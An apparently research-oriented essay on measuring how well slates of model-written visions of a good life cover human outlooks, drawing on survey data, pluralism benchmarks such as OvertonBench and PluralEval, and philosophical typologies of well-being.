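Survey scores for language models depend on details that shouldn't matter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions to five leading models of the time and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. Answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries.

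In another test, GPT-4o's forced choices seemed to favor lives in some countries over others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A coder who has to answer every question for a vision could likewise invent positions that aren't in it, so the options should always include "not stated in the text".

Khan and colleagues also had models answer as people from 15 countries. With a simple prompt, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people of different countries, and an optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. This casts doubt on personas like those in Xu and colleagues' study. However, national results lie close together partly because each combines many people's answers, so a single real person's answers might also be further from the national results than those results are from one another.

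Some of the instability can be reduced, and Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. In 2022, Johnson asked Google's PaLM model each question in 6 to 20 wordings and averaged the results. PaLM also favoured the answer "very important" whatever the question, so Johnson divided each answer's probability by its probability in neutral contexts. This roughly halved the figure for "very important" on a question about religion.

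A slate is easier to measure than a model's own opinions because its text is fixed and only the coder's reading of it can vary. A researcher can measure that variation by asking the coder the same questions in different wordings and orders, and by comparing the results with people's answers. If a vision's position shifts by more than the radius between readings, its coverage score means very little.

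### Disagreement within countries

A slate with one vision for each country's average would miss most of the world's disagreement. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) estimated the attitudes of 1.14 million people and found that 76% of the variation in social liberalism and 88% of the variation in economic views lie within countries. The paper corrected for measurement error and for differences between survey programmes, both of which can look like disagreement.

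If half the people in a country are at −2 on an axis and half are at 2, the average is 0, where nobody is. A vision at 0 would match the country's average exactly but, with a radius of 1, cover none of its people. Xu and colleagues use the most common answers, which has a similar effect because it drops every minority view.

The map's country averages are not a good reference set for a slate that individuals will choose from, even if those averages are stable. The map can reasonably be defended as a way to compare societies, which was its purpose. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that researchers have found similar dimensions at different times and in independent studies, and the World Values Survey reports that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable since the early 1980s.

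The survey's data include each person's answers, so coverage can be measured as a share of respondents, as in the example above. Breaking the result down by group also helps, because it can show gaps that a single figure would hide. *DVMap* (2026) found that religion, income or occupation often predicts a person's values in a particular area better than country does. A slate might, for example, cover 70% of respondents overall but only 20% of the most religious.

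### What two axes and 240 questions leave out

According to Johnson, the map explains about 71% of the variation between societies, but Tao and colleagues found that it explains only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers. People with quite different values can therefore have the same position on the map. A patriotic atheist and a believer with no national pride would be close together on the vertical axis if they agreed about everything else, because God and national pride have similar loadings (0.70 and 0.60).

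In the invented example, pleasure and getting what one wants also shared a position. Slate B would still have covered 50% of respondents at a radius of 1 with only obedience to God and pleasure. The map is more useful for finding gaps in a slate than for confirming that it is complete. A slate with no vision near the traditional end probably lacks an outlook that many people hold, but a vision near a respondent may have little to do with what that person cares about.

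Using more questions reduces this problem. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. When they included most of the dimensions, the match was close. This is a reason to base the distance on all 223 questions rather than on two axes, although each vision will then leave more questions unanswered.

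More questions can't help if they are about the wrong things. *ACE-Align* sorts 240 questions from wave 7 by topic:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Social values, norms and stereotypes | 44 |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 36 |
| Political interest and participation | 36 |
| Political culture and regimes | 25 |
| Ethical values | 23 |
| Security | 21 |
| Religious values | 12 |
| Happiness and wellbeing | 11 |
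| Other topics | 32 |

Only 11 of the World Values Survey's questions are about happiness and wellbeing, and the answer to a question like "how happy are you?" doesn't show whether a person thinks happiness is what makes a life good. Hedonists and people who live for duty can both be happy or miserable.

The survey also records few of people's reasons for valuing things. Two visions that prize friendship, one for its own sake and the other for the pleasure it brings, could receive identical answers throughout. The questionnaire can pick up some differences in reasons indirectly, since answers about faith, family and what children should learn carry some information about what people find worthwhile. The two women who look after their ageing fathers, for example, would at least differ on the importance of God.

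One remedy is to write new questions based on the visions. Friedman and colleagues trained language models to extract statements from a text and sort them into observations, evaluations and agendas (claims about what people should do). The statements are specific enough for people to agree or disagree with, and two judges could not reliably tell the models' extractions from those of human annotators. Applied to slate B, the method might produce "a life is good if it is pleasant" and "people should develop their highest abilities". But World Values Survey respondents haven't rated those statements, so the researcher would need to run a new survey or compare the slate with [what people write in their own words](#).

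## Does a slate cover what people say in their own words?

Survey questions fix the categories in advance, and the World Values Survey's questions record few of people's reasons. A researcher can avoid both problems by asking an open question, such as "What makes a life go well, and why?", and using the written answers as the reference set. Coverage is then the share of those answers, or of the viewpoints in them, that at least one vision in the slate matches.

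The main difficulty is deciding when an item on a slate matches what a person said. Researchers have assessed matches with text embeddings, LLM judges and ratings from the people who hold each view. The evidence comes from studies of uses for a rope, fan fiction, political opinions, book reviews and similar material, rather than conceptions of the good.

### Neighbourhoods around human texts

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Zini Yang, Emily Wenger and Richard Jean So embed every human and model text and draw a neighbourhood of the same radius around each human one. To set the radius, they measure the distance from each human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour and take the median. They then calculate two scores:

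LLM Coverage = human texts with a model text in their neighbourhood ÷ all human texts

In-Boundary Rate = model texts inside a human neighbourhood ÷ all model texts

In their example, four people each suggest a use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. These are close to three of the four human answers, so LLM Coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one, so the In-Boundary Rate is 2/3. The two scores resemble Wu and Bodhwani's coverage and validity, but they count individual texts instead of outlooks, so an idea that many people had counts many times.

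A coverage score is hard to interpret without knowing what people would score on the same test. Yang and colleagues therefore split the human texts into two equal halves at random. They used one half as the reference set and scored the other half and an equally large sample of model texts against it. They averaged the results over 50 such splits.

| Task | Texts per sample | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-Boundary Rate, models | In-Boundary Rate, people |
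|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ten words as different as possible | 500 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models' texts were inside the human boundary more often than people's own texts were. This is mostly because the models rarely wrote anything unusual, so it doesn't count in their favour. The figures are averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

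Each model ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 for rope uses, from 0.22 to 0.55 for word lists and from 0.40 to 0.53 for fan fiction. But it also lowered the In-Boundary Rate, which fell from 0.97 to 0.92 for rope uses.

Pooling all the texts from all five models at both temperatures raised coverage to about 0.74, 0.79 and 0.69 on the three tasks. This was 0.10 to 0.19 below the human scores, even though the pool had ten times as many texts as the human sample. When Yang and colleagues kept the total number of texts fixed, the mixture beat the best single model on only one task, by 0.01. The fixed-total comparison is more relevant to a slate because a slate has room for only a few visions.

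### Which human texts do models miss?

Models mostly miss the unusual texts. Yang and colleagues ranked the human texts from most central to most peripheral in the embedding space. In the most peripheral 30%, people covered 62% to 67% of the texts, depending on the task, while the best model for each task covered only 15% to 27%. These texts have embeddings far from the others, but their content isn't necessarily rare in society.

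This method lets a researcher read what the model missed. In the fan fiction, 89% of the covered human passages named an established Harry Potter character, compared with 60% of the uncovered ones. Reading the uncovered answers about the good life could similarly show whether they share a religion, a stage of life or a kind of reason.

The results depend on embeddings, mainly from all-mpnet-base-v2, which chose the wrong text about 92% of the time on Blair and colleagues' hard triplets. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other encoders, and every model still covered less than people did on every task. But those encoders are also general-purpose, so they may share this weakness.

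A check of the matches is more informative. Two people and two LLM judges compared 600 pairs of texts without knowing which ones the method had matched. For rope uses, they rated 77% of the covered human texts and 23% of the uncovered ones as clearly similar to the nearest model text. For fan fiction, they rated 52% of covered texts and 32% of uncovered ones as clearly similar in theme, and 32% and 11% as clearly similar in specific events. Visions are more like short stories than like rope uses, so many embedding matches between visions and human answers would probably be loose.

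Coverage also rises with the number of texts. On the rope task, the best model covered 0.33 of the human answers with 200 texts and 0.62 with 2,000, while people covered 0.63 and 0.89. A slate of ten visions will miss most of a large reference set, so its coverage should be compared with that of ten human answers rather than with full coverage.

### Asking the people who hold each view

OvertonBench relies on people instead of embeddings to decide what counts as a match. To build it, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions, of which 15 were political and 45 covered subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant answered three of them. For each question, the participant:

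1. wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters
2. rated answers from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how far each one represented their perspective
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group rated the model's answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints the model covers, averaged over the questions.

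Participants approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own group and 49% of those by other people. Some of that gap is guaranteed, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes.

The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose to 0.687. This pooled score is the closest of these figures to a slate's coverage, because a slate also needs only one item to represent each view. The comparison is imperfect because nobody asked the models to give answers that differed from one another.

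They also report a weighted score that counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, the view that laws should be stricter (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), so its unweighted score was 2/6 = 0.33 and its weighted score was about 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

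Very small groups can dominate the unweighted score. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm allowed groups of one. On gay conversion therapy, it found 13 viewpoints, and the published scores imply that at least 11 had only one member. Three models each scored just 2/13 = 0.15, although the two viewpoints they covered included 82% of the participants. Whether rare views should count equally depends on what the slate is for, but one person's votes are weak evidence of a separate viewpoint.

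The models also did badly on common views. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

These scores would be much higher if a slate only had to mention what people value. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the OvertonScore to medical decisions and counted a side as covered if the model's explanation mentioned values that supported it. Average coverage was 0.86. The scores aren't directly comparable because the subject is different, but a slate could easily mention faith, family and achievement without satisfying anyone who builds their life around one of them.

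### Can a model replace the participants?

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the 15 political questions. They gave it what a participant had written and that person's ratings of the other seven models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other seven ratings was almost as good, with an error of 0.70.

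They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones, but this figure is less impressive than it looks. To calculate it, they replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, ranked all eight models again and compared the new ranking with the original. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the results. The correlation was bound to be high because each new ranking still used human ratings for seven of the eight models.

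The paper lists eight predicted scores and eight human scores, and their rank correlation is only about 0.26. It is this low mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh on the human scores and first on the judge's predictions. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are also close together, so small errors can change the order.

The only OvertonBench results for newer models come from the same judge: 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The judge's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was off by 0.10, so Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 are effectively tied. In June 2026, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' project website still listed only the original eight models.

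Evidence from other kinds of writing suggests that the gap between models and people has not closed. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared equal-sized samples of responses from people and GPT-5-mini on college admissions essays and two creativity tasks. The human responses added more to the range of ideas than the model's did.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted research ideas by the opportunity they pursued and the method they used. Even the closest models differed from people, with a total variation distance of 0.35 for opportunities (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.21 for methods (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Between 23% and 39% of the models' ideas used synthesis or unification as a method, compared with 5% of human ideas. If models do the same when they write about values, they will tend to blend several popular goods, as in slate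 A.

### Covering every topic but few perspectives

PluralEval replaces recruited participants and their votes with online discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. They split the comments into single opinions and grouped those that made the same point. An LLM judge then identifies which of these points a model's response makes. This is much cheaper than running a new study for every question, and the threads contain views that people gave without a researcher asking.

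The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. It mostly erred by being too lenient, accepting opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, since the judge is lenient with all of them. But the leniency inflates measured coverage, and would probably help a slate of vague visions more than a slate of precise ones.

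They also found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. A person who wants a broad slate would therefore do better to leave their own values out of the prompt.

Splitting texts into single opinions loses the way people combine them. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, studied both single opinions and their combinations in reviews of 100 books. They grouped similar sentences from human reviews into "aspects", such as praise for the plot or complaints about the ending. They then described each review by how many of its sentences belonged to each aspect, and grouped reviews with similar profiles into five "perspectives" per book.

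Giving a Gemini 2.5 model a different persona for every review raised its coverage of aspects from 71.8% to 97.9%, but its coverage of perspectives only from 28.5% to 33.8%. Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. No model covered more than 52% of the perspectives under any prompt.

Part of this gap may be unrelated to perspectives. Majer and colleagues grouped the reviews by counts of sentences, so if a model's reviews were all about the same length, they could fall into one or two groups for that reason alone. They also fixed the number of perspectives at five for every book, however much its readers disagreed.

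Still, survey data show a similar pattern. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated respondents resembled real ones across a whole questionnaire. No model covered the real respondents as well as a human sample did. With the main settings, every model did worse than a baseline that picked each answer independently, ignoring which answers go together. This problem was not visible in scores calculated one question at a time.

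The same could happen with conceptions of the good. A person who values friendship and nature because God commands people to love their neighbours and look after creation would find both goods in slate A, but not her outlook. Researchers should therefore keep each human answer in the reference set whole, as they should keep each vision whole when they count outlooks.

### Running the test on the good life

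The OvertonBench design needs few changes to work with conceptions of the good:

1. Ask people what makes a life go well and why. Allow more than 300 characters, which is enough for a list of goods but not always for the reasons.
2. Have each person vote on other people's answers. The question should be whether an answer gives their own view and reasons, because almost anyone would agree with a statement in praise of friendship.
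3. Group people by their votes, and report groups of one or two people separately.
4. Have everyone rate each vision in the slate, from 1 to 5, for how fully it expresses their own view.
5. Count an outlook as covered if the people who hold it give at least one vision an average of 4 or more.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a slate of the same length made from other people's answers, rewritten in the style of the visions.

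The last step adds Yang and colleagues' matched human sample, which OvertonBench lacks. The table gives an invented example with five outlooks. Each rating is a group's average for the vision it liked best.

| What the group holds to be good | Share of people | Best rating, slate A | Best rating, slate B | Chance that four random people include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving God | 30% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 76% |
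| Close relationships | 30% | 4.2 | 2.8 | 76% |
| Enjoyment | 20% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 59% |
| Developing one's abilities | 15% | 3.1 | 4.2 | 48% |
| Living in harmony with nature | 5% | 4.1 | 1.9 | 19% |

Slate A covers two of the five outlooks, held by 35% of people, and slate B covers three, held by 65%. If each person's answer covers only that person's outlook, four people chosen at random would on average cover 2.8 outlooks, held by 65% of people. Slate B therefore covers about as much as four random people would, and slate A clearly covers less. Both fall well short of the best possible slate of four single-outlook visions, which would cover four outlooks held by 95% of people.

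Such a study could be more precise than OvertonBench without being larger. OvertonBench spread its participants over 60 questions, so a view held by 5% of people had about three holders. If all 1,208 participants answered the same question, such a view would have about 60.

### Existing collections of answers

Some of the 60 questions in OvertonBench are close to the subject, such as those on the purpose of human existence, the most important thing in a family, the core values to teach children and what makes a good man. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have released their dataset, so a researcher could start with it. However, about 60 short answers per question would show only the most common outlooks.

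PRISM, the dataset that supplied those questions, may be more useful because its survey asked 1,500 participants from many countries to describe their values and guiding principles in their own words. But it can't replace the votes and ratings. As *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out, PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so there is no shared set of responses for which a researcher could measure approval. An LLM judge or an embedding would have to match the slate to participants' statements, with the problems described above.

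Researchers could run the PluralEval pipeline on Reddit threads about what makes life worthwhile. One of the paper's reviewers objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection process finds. They recommend recording who judged each view reasonable. A slate that covers everything in an English-language online sample may still miss outlooks common among people who never take part in such samples.

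New collections carry another risk, because some participants now have a language model write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model answers to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The model answers mentioned a median of four themes each, against one for people, but were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 against 0.35. If such answers get into the reference set, a slate will seem to cover human views when it is partly matching other model output. Majer and colleagues avoided this by using reviews collected no later than 2017. A researcher who needs new answers about the good life could collect them in person or by hand, at least for a subsample, and check whether the slate covers those answers less well.

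## Can philosophical typologies serve as a checklist?

Surveys and written answers contain only the outlooks that participants held and managed to express. Philosophers have tried to list the possible answers to what makes a life go well, including ones that few people would give. A researcher who uses such a list as the reference set needs no participants, but the coverage score depends on who wrote the list and how they divided it up.

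### The standard division

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of well-being into three kinds, and many philosophers still start from them:

- On hedonistic theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one.
- On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires.
- On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The goods might include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of beauty.

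Theories of the same kind can disagree sharply. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. A hedonist who counts only pleasant feelings would conclude that he chose the worse state of mind, while a preference-hedonist, who counts whichever experiences a person prefers, would conclude that he chose the better one.

Desire theories also vary. On the simplest version, if you hope a sick stranger recovers and he does, your life goes better even if you never hear about it. Parfit finds this implausible and considers a "Success Theory" that counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, an exile who wanted to be a good parent has a worse life if his children fail because of how he raised them, even if he never finds out.

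Perfectionist theories, which go back to Aristotle, hold that a life goes well when a person develops the capacities central to human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well being* treats Aristotelian accounts as a version of the objective list, but other philosophers list them as a separate kind of theory. Hybrid theories combine these kinds. Parfit ends with a hybrid in which knowledge, love and beauty are worth little to a person who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure in many other things is worth nothing.

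### What is good, and why it is good

In *Classifying theories of welfare*, Woodard (2012) argues that philosophers should drop the three-way division because it leaves out some serious theories, such as Wayne Sumner's view that well-being is happiness with one's life that doesn't rest on fundamental mistakes about it. The division also conflates two questions that the philosopher Roger Crisp had separated. The enumerative question is which things are good for a person, and the explanatory question is why they are good. Two people who agree that pleasure is the only good might disagree about whether it is good because of how it feels, because people desire it, because it has objective value or, in Woodard's example, because the god Dionysus made it so.

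Woodard therefore proposes two classifications. The first sorts answers to the enumerative question by whether they count only experiences, and whether they count only satisfied desires, which gives four categories. The second sorts explanations:

- Subjective theories explain why something is good for a person entirely by her own attitudes.
- Objective theories appeal to objective values, perhaps along with other things.
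- Naturalist theories appeal to neither objective values nor attitudes alone. An example is a theory based on biological function.
- No-answer theories deny that there is a single informative explanation. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thought it unlikely that all good things share a property that makes them good.

Together the two classifications give sixteen combinations.

The explanatory question matters for slates because two visions can list the same goods for opposed reasons. Suppose two visions each describe a town where nobody deceives anyone, and both count this among the things that make life there good. In one, deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived. In the other, people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. Parfit uses this reversal to separate the Success Theory from objective lists. A coder can bring out the difference by asking what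 each vision implies about someone whose friends deceive her:

| Case | Preference-hedonism | Success Theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would mind, but never finds out | Not bad for her | Bad for her | Bad for her |
| She would not mind even if she knew | Not bad for her | Not bad for her | Bad for her |

Most visions won't discuss cases like these. Researchers could prompt the model to include one in every vision, so the coder doesn't have to guess.

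### Ways to live

Psychological typologies come with data on how many people find each entry appealing. The typology most like a slate is Charles Morris's set of thirteen "ways to live", each described in a short passage. They include cultivating independence of persons and things, showing sympathetic concern for others, controlling the self stoically and obeying the cosmic purposes. According to Rivkin, writing in *The Harvard Crimson*, Morris collected data from students in nine countries starting in 1948, with help from UNESCO. Students rated each way from 1 (dislike very much) to 7 (like very much).

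The ratings differed greatly between countries, as the rankings in *A Comparative Research on the "Ways-To-Live" by Morris' Value Scale* (Tanaka and Kosukegawa, 1968) show. Obeying the cosmic purposes ranked first among 523 Chinese students in 1948 and last among 2,015 American students in 1951. Among Japanese students it ranked last in 1949 and seventh in 1964. An American author who kept only the ways that local students liked would have deleted the one Chinese students ranked first.

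Tanaka and Kosukegawa also gave the scale to 47 students at Christian seminaries in Tokyo, who rated obeying the cosmic purposes at 5.78 on average, their highest rating for any way. Two groups of ordinary Japanese students gave it 4.54 and 4.76. American Protestants had given it only 2.61, but Morris had asked mainly about their parents' religion. The samples are small and more than half a century old, so they don't show how common these outlooks are now. But they suggest that a list tested on students in general could undervalue what committed believers live by.

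The number of entries is also somewhat arbitrary. A later version of the questionnaire, which Kilby gave to Indian, American and Japanese students, has 32 statements.

### Basic values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has broader evidence. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report that people in almost all of the 63 nations studied recognised its ten types of value: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *10 Basic Value Types* explains that the values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

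Everyone has these motives to some degree, whereas Morris's ways are alternatives to one another. A single vision can easily draw on three or four of Schwartz's values, so they make a poor checklist for a slate. Slate A's autonomy and creative work belong under self-direction, friendship under benevolence, and care for nature under universalism. In slate B, pleasure belongs under hedonism, obedience to God under tradition and, more loosely, developing the highest abilities under achievement. Getting what one wants fits none of the ten values, because it doesn't specify what people want. Both slates cover three values, but every vision in slate A covers all three of that slate's values.

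### Adding values from other traditions

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put together a longer list for a system that writes a comment from the standpoint of each of several values and then combines the comments. Its 31 entries are Schwartz's ten values, six dimensions of culture, seven moral theories, four values related to AI safety, and four from outside the Western societies that most psychologists study (face, karma, honour and spirituality). The moral theories include Confucianism and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that holds that people become fully human through their relationships with others.

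A list can contain an entry that the system almost never uses. For each question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values. If it picked at random, it would choose each value for 19% of questions. When the system was meant to cover all reasonable answers, the classifier picked harmfulness for 66% of questions and commonsense morality for 53%. It picked Confucianism for 22%, karma for 15%, honour for 9%, spirituality for 2.5%, face for 0.8% and Ubuntu for 0.7%. Many of the test questions are about health care, which may explain part of the gap, but it's hard to believe that spirituality bears on so few decisions about illness and death.

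The longer list also made little difference to coverage. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with one that always used Schwartz's ten values. Across six models, choosing six values from the list of 31 changed coverage by between −1.4 and +2.4 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Schwartz version had ten comments to combine and theirs had six.

The list would need editing before it could serve as a checklist for conceptions of the good. Toxicity and harmfulness are things to avoid, and utilitarianism is a theory of right action that can be paired with several views of what is good. Zheng and colleagues accept some overlap between entries for the sake of breadth, which is reasonable when writing comments, but in a coverage score, overlap lets one conception count several times.

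### A taxonomy built from conversations

A researcher could build the list from data instead of theory. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. They had a Claude model name the values expressed in the assistant's replies, which produced 3,307 distinct values. They then clustered these by their embeddings into 266 groups, then 26 larger groups, and finally five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

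The taxonomy is detailed enough to distinguish personal, team, patient and learner autonomy, and it includes rare values such as filial piety. Huang and colleagues also found an apparent equivalent for every value in Schwartz's theory. But the most common values are those of a good assistant. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%.

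The taxonomy's top level would wrongly rank slate A above slate B. Three of slate B's four outlooks would fall into the personal group, which contains pleasure, spiritual fulfilment and personal growth, and the fourth, getting what one wants, has no obvious place. Slate A would cover at least two groups, because artistic expression is personal and friendship is presumably social. The lower levels would separate slate B's outlooks, but they record what is valued and not why.

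Using this list as a checklist is also circular. The list contains what Claude expressed while helping its users, so it can't include an outlook that neither Claude nor its users brought up. A slate written by a similar model could cover the whole list and share all its gaps. The taxonomy is better suited to showing which values a model uses by default than which ones it lacks.

### Coding a slate

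Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, recommends giving up the search for a single tree of theories and using several distinctions that cut across one another. For a slate, this suggests coding each vision on four axes:

1. **What is good?** The coder lists everything the vision treats as good for its own sake.
2. **Why is it good?** The options are Woodard's four kinds of explanation, plus a divine or cosmic purpose.
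3. **For whom?** The good in question might be that of individuals, a family or community, all of humanity, other living things or God.
4. **On whose authority?** The final verdict on what is good might belong to the person herself, a community or tradition, experts or God.

As with survey questions, every axis needs a "not stated" option, and coders should quote the words that support each code. Theory names should be removed from the visions before coding starts, so that coders don't classify a vision as hedonist only because it says "a hedonist town".

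The fourth axis concerns epistemic authority, meaning who knows what is good for a person. It is easy to confuse with political authority, meaning who gets to decide what happens to her, but Clark separates the two. You may have the right to manage your own pension while knowing much less about pensions than a financial adviser. In slate A, crews set their own hours and people pick their own way of living. This gives them political authority but does not show whether they could be wrong about what is good for them, so the fourth axis should be coded "not stated".

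Two people should code the visions independently, and the researcher should report their agreement on each axis. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who use one code most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two coders agree on 75% of visions and would have agreed on 40% by chance, then:

Kappa = (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.427, which they call moderate, for a related task in which two people judged which of two responses better reflected pluralistic values. Four visions are far too few to estimate kappa, so the coders should first practise on a hundred or so from many slates. Agreement will probably be lowest on why something is good, since visions often omit this.

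If language models do the coding, it's safer to have them choose categories than rate how strongly a vision supports a value. Kim and colleagues had several models rate texts from −10 (strongly opposes a value) to 10 (strongly supports it). On 48% of items, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. This fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against one another. To assign categories, Kim and colleagues used a panel of seven models and accepted a label if it had five votes or a two-vote lead. Otherwise, the models voted again with "neutral" as an extra option.

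### Filling the live cells

It makes more sense to cross only the first two axes and report the others separately, because crossing all four would produce hundreds of cells, nearly all of them empty for a short slate. A cell is live if the researcher can name a person or tradition that holds that combination of what is good and why. The table lists ten live cells as examples and shows which of them each slate fills on a generous reading.

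| What is good | Why | Who holds it | Slate A | Slate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How it feels | Classical hedonists | | Vision 1 |
| Experiences a person prefers | She prefers them | Preference-hedonists | | |
| Whatever a person wants | She wants it | Desire theorists | | Vision 2 |
| Several goods | They have objective value | Objective list theorists | Visions 1–4 | |
| Several goods, if she enjoys them | Objective value and her attitude together | Hybrid theorists | | |
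| Developed abilities | They fulfil human nature | Perfectionists | | Vision 4 |
| Happiness without serious mistakes | She endorses her own life | Sumner | | |
| Several goods | A different reason for each | Scanlon | | |
| Obedience to God | God commands it | Many religious believers | | Vision 3 |
| A life shared with others | People become fully human through others | Ubuntu thinkers | | |

Slate A fills one of the ten live cells, and slate B fills four, the most that four single-outlook visions could fill. The researcher can also report the Hill number of order 1, an effective number of cells that reflects how evenly the visions are spread. It is 1 for slate A and 4 for slate B. In a longer slate, it falls below the number of filled cells when most of the visions share one cell.

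The generous reading supplies reasons that the texts don't give. Slate A's visions never explain why friendship or wild meadows are good, so they could also belong in Scanlon's row. Slate B's first vision doesn't explain why enjoyment is good, and its fourth could rest on human nature or on objective value. Obedience to God might be good because God commands it, or because God knows what will make people happy. On a strict reading, only slate B's second vision gives a reason, since desire theorists usually explain why something is good just by saying that someone wants it. Slate A then fills no cells and slate B fills one, so slate B still ranks higher, but neither is much use to someone who wants to know why she should live in a particular way.

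The other two axes reveal a gap that counting outlooks would not. All eight visions are about the good of the people who live in each place, although some of slate A's might also value nature for its own sake. Neither slate has a vision that puts the family line, animals or God first. On authority, obedience to God implies that God decides what is good, and getting what one wants implies that each person does. The other six visions don't specify who decides.

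### Limits of the checklist

Eight of the ten rows in the table come from academic philosophy, and most of them mark distinctions that few people outside the field would draw. Religious believers share one row, although a Sufi and a Calvinist would disagree about a great deal. A slate could fill 80% of the cells without including any religious vision.

The typologies behind the table have the same bias. On Parfit's division, obedience to God has to go under objective lists, which Clark calls an "everything else bin". Under Woodard's definitions, an explanation that appeals only to God's command would count as naturalist, alongside biological function, because it appeals to neither attitudes nor objective values. Splitting the religious row would help, but the researcher would have to decide how finely. Reporting coverage separately for each tradition makes that choice visible. A survey can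 then show which of the missing outlooks have many adherents, although the cultural map could not separate most of these rows.

Even a fair list can lack a whole dimension. Clark describes two lives with the same successes and losses, but in one the successes come early and in the other they come late. Many people think the second life is better, but someone who adds up the good and bad parts must rate them equal. A vision built on the idea that the order of events matters would look ordinary on all four axes.

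Some cells have no defenders. Woodard accepts that some of his sixteen combinations may be unappealing. For example, Mill held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, whether or not the person agrees, and it is hard to see how that could follow from the person's own attitudes. Counting such cells would reward a model for inventing positions that nobody holds. But a researcher could raise the score by removing them, since four filled cells are 25% of sixteen but 40% of ten. The researcher should therefore decide which cells count, and name a defender for each, before seeing any slate.

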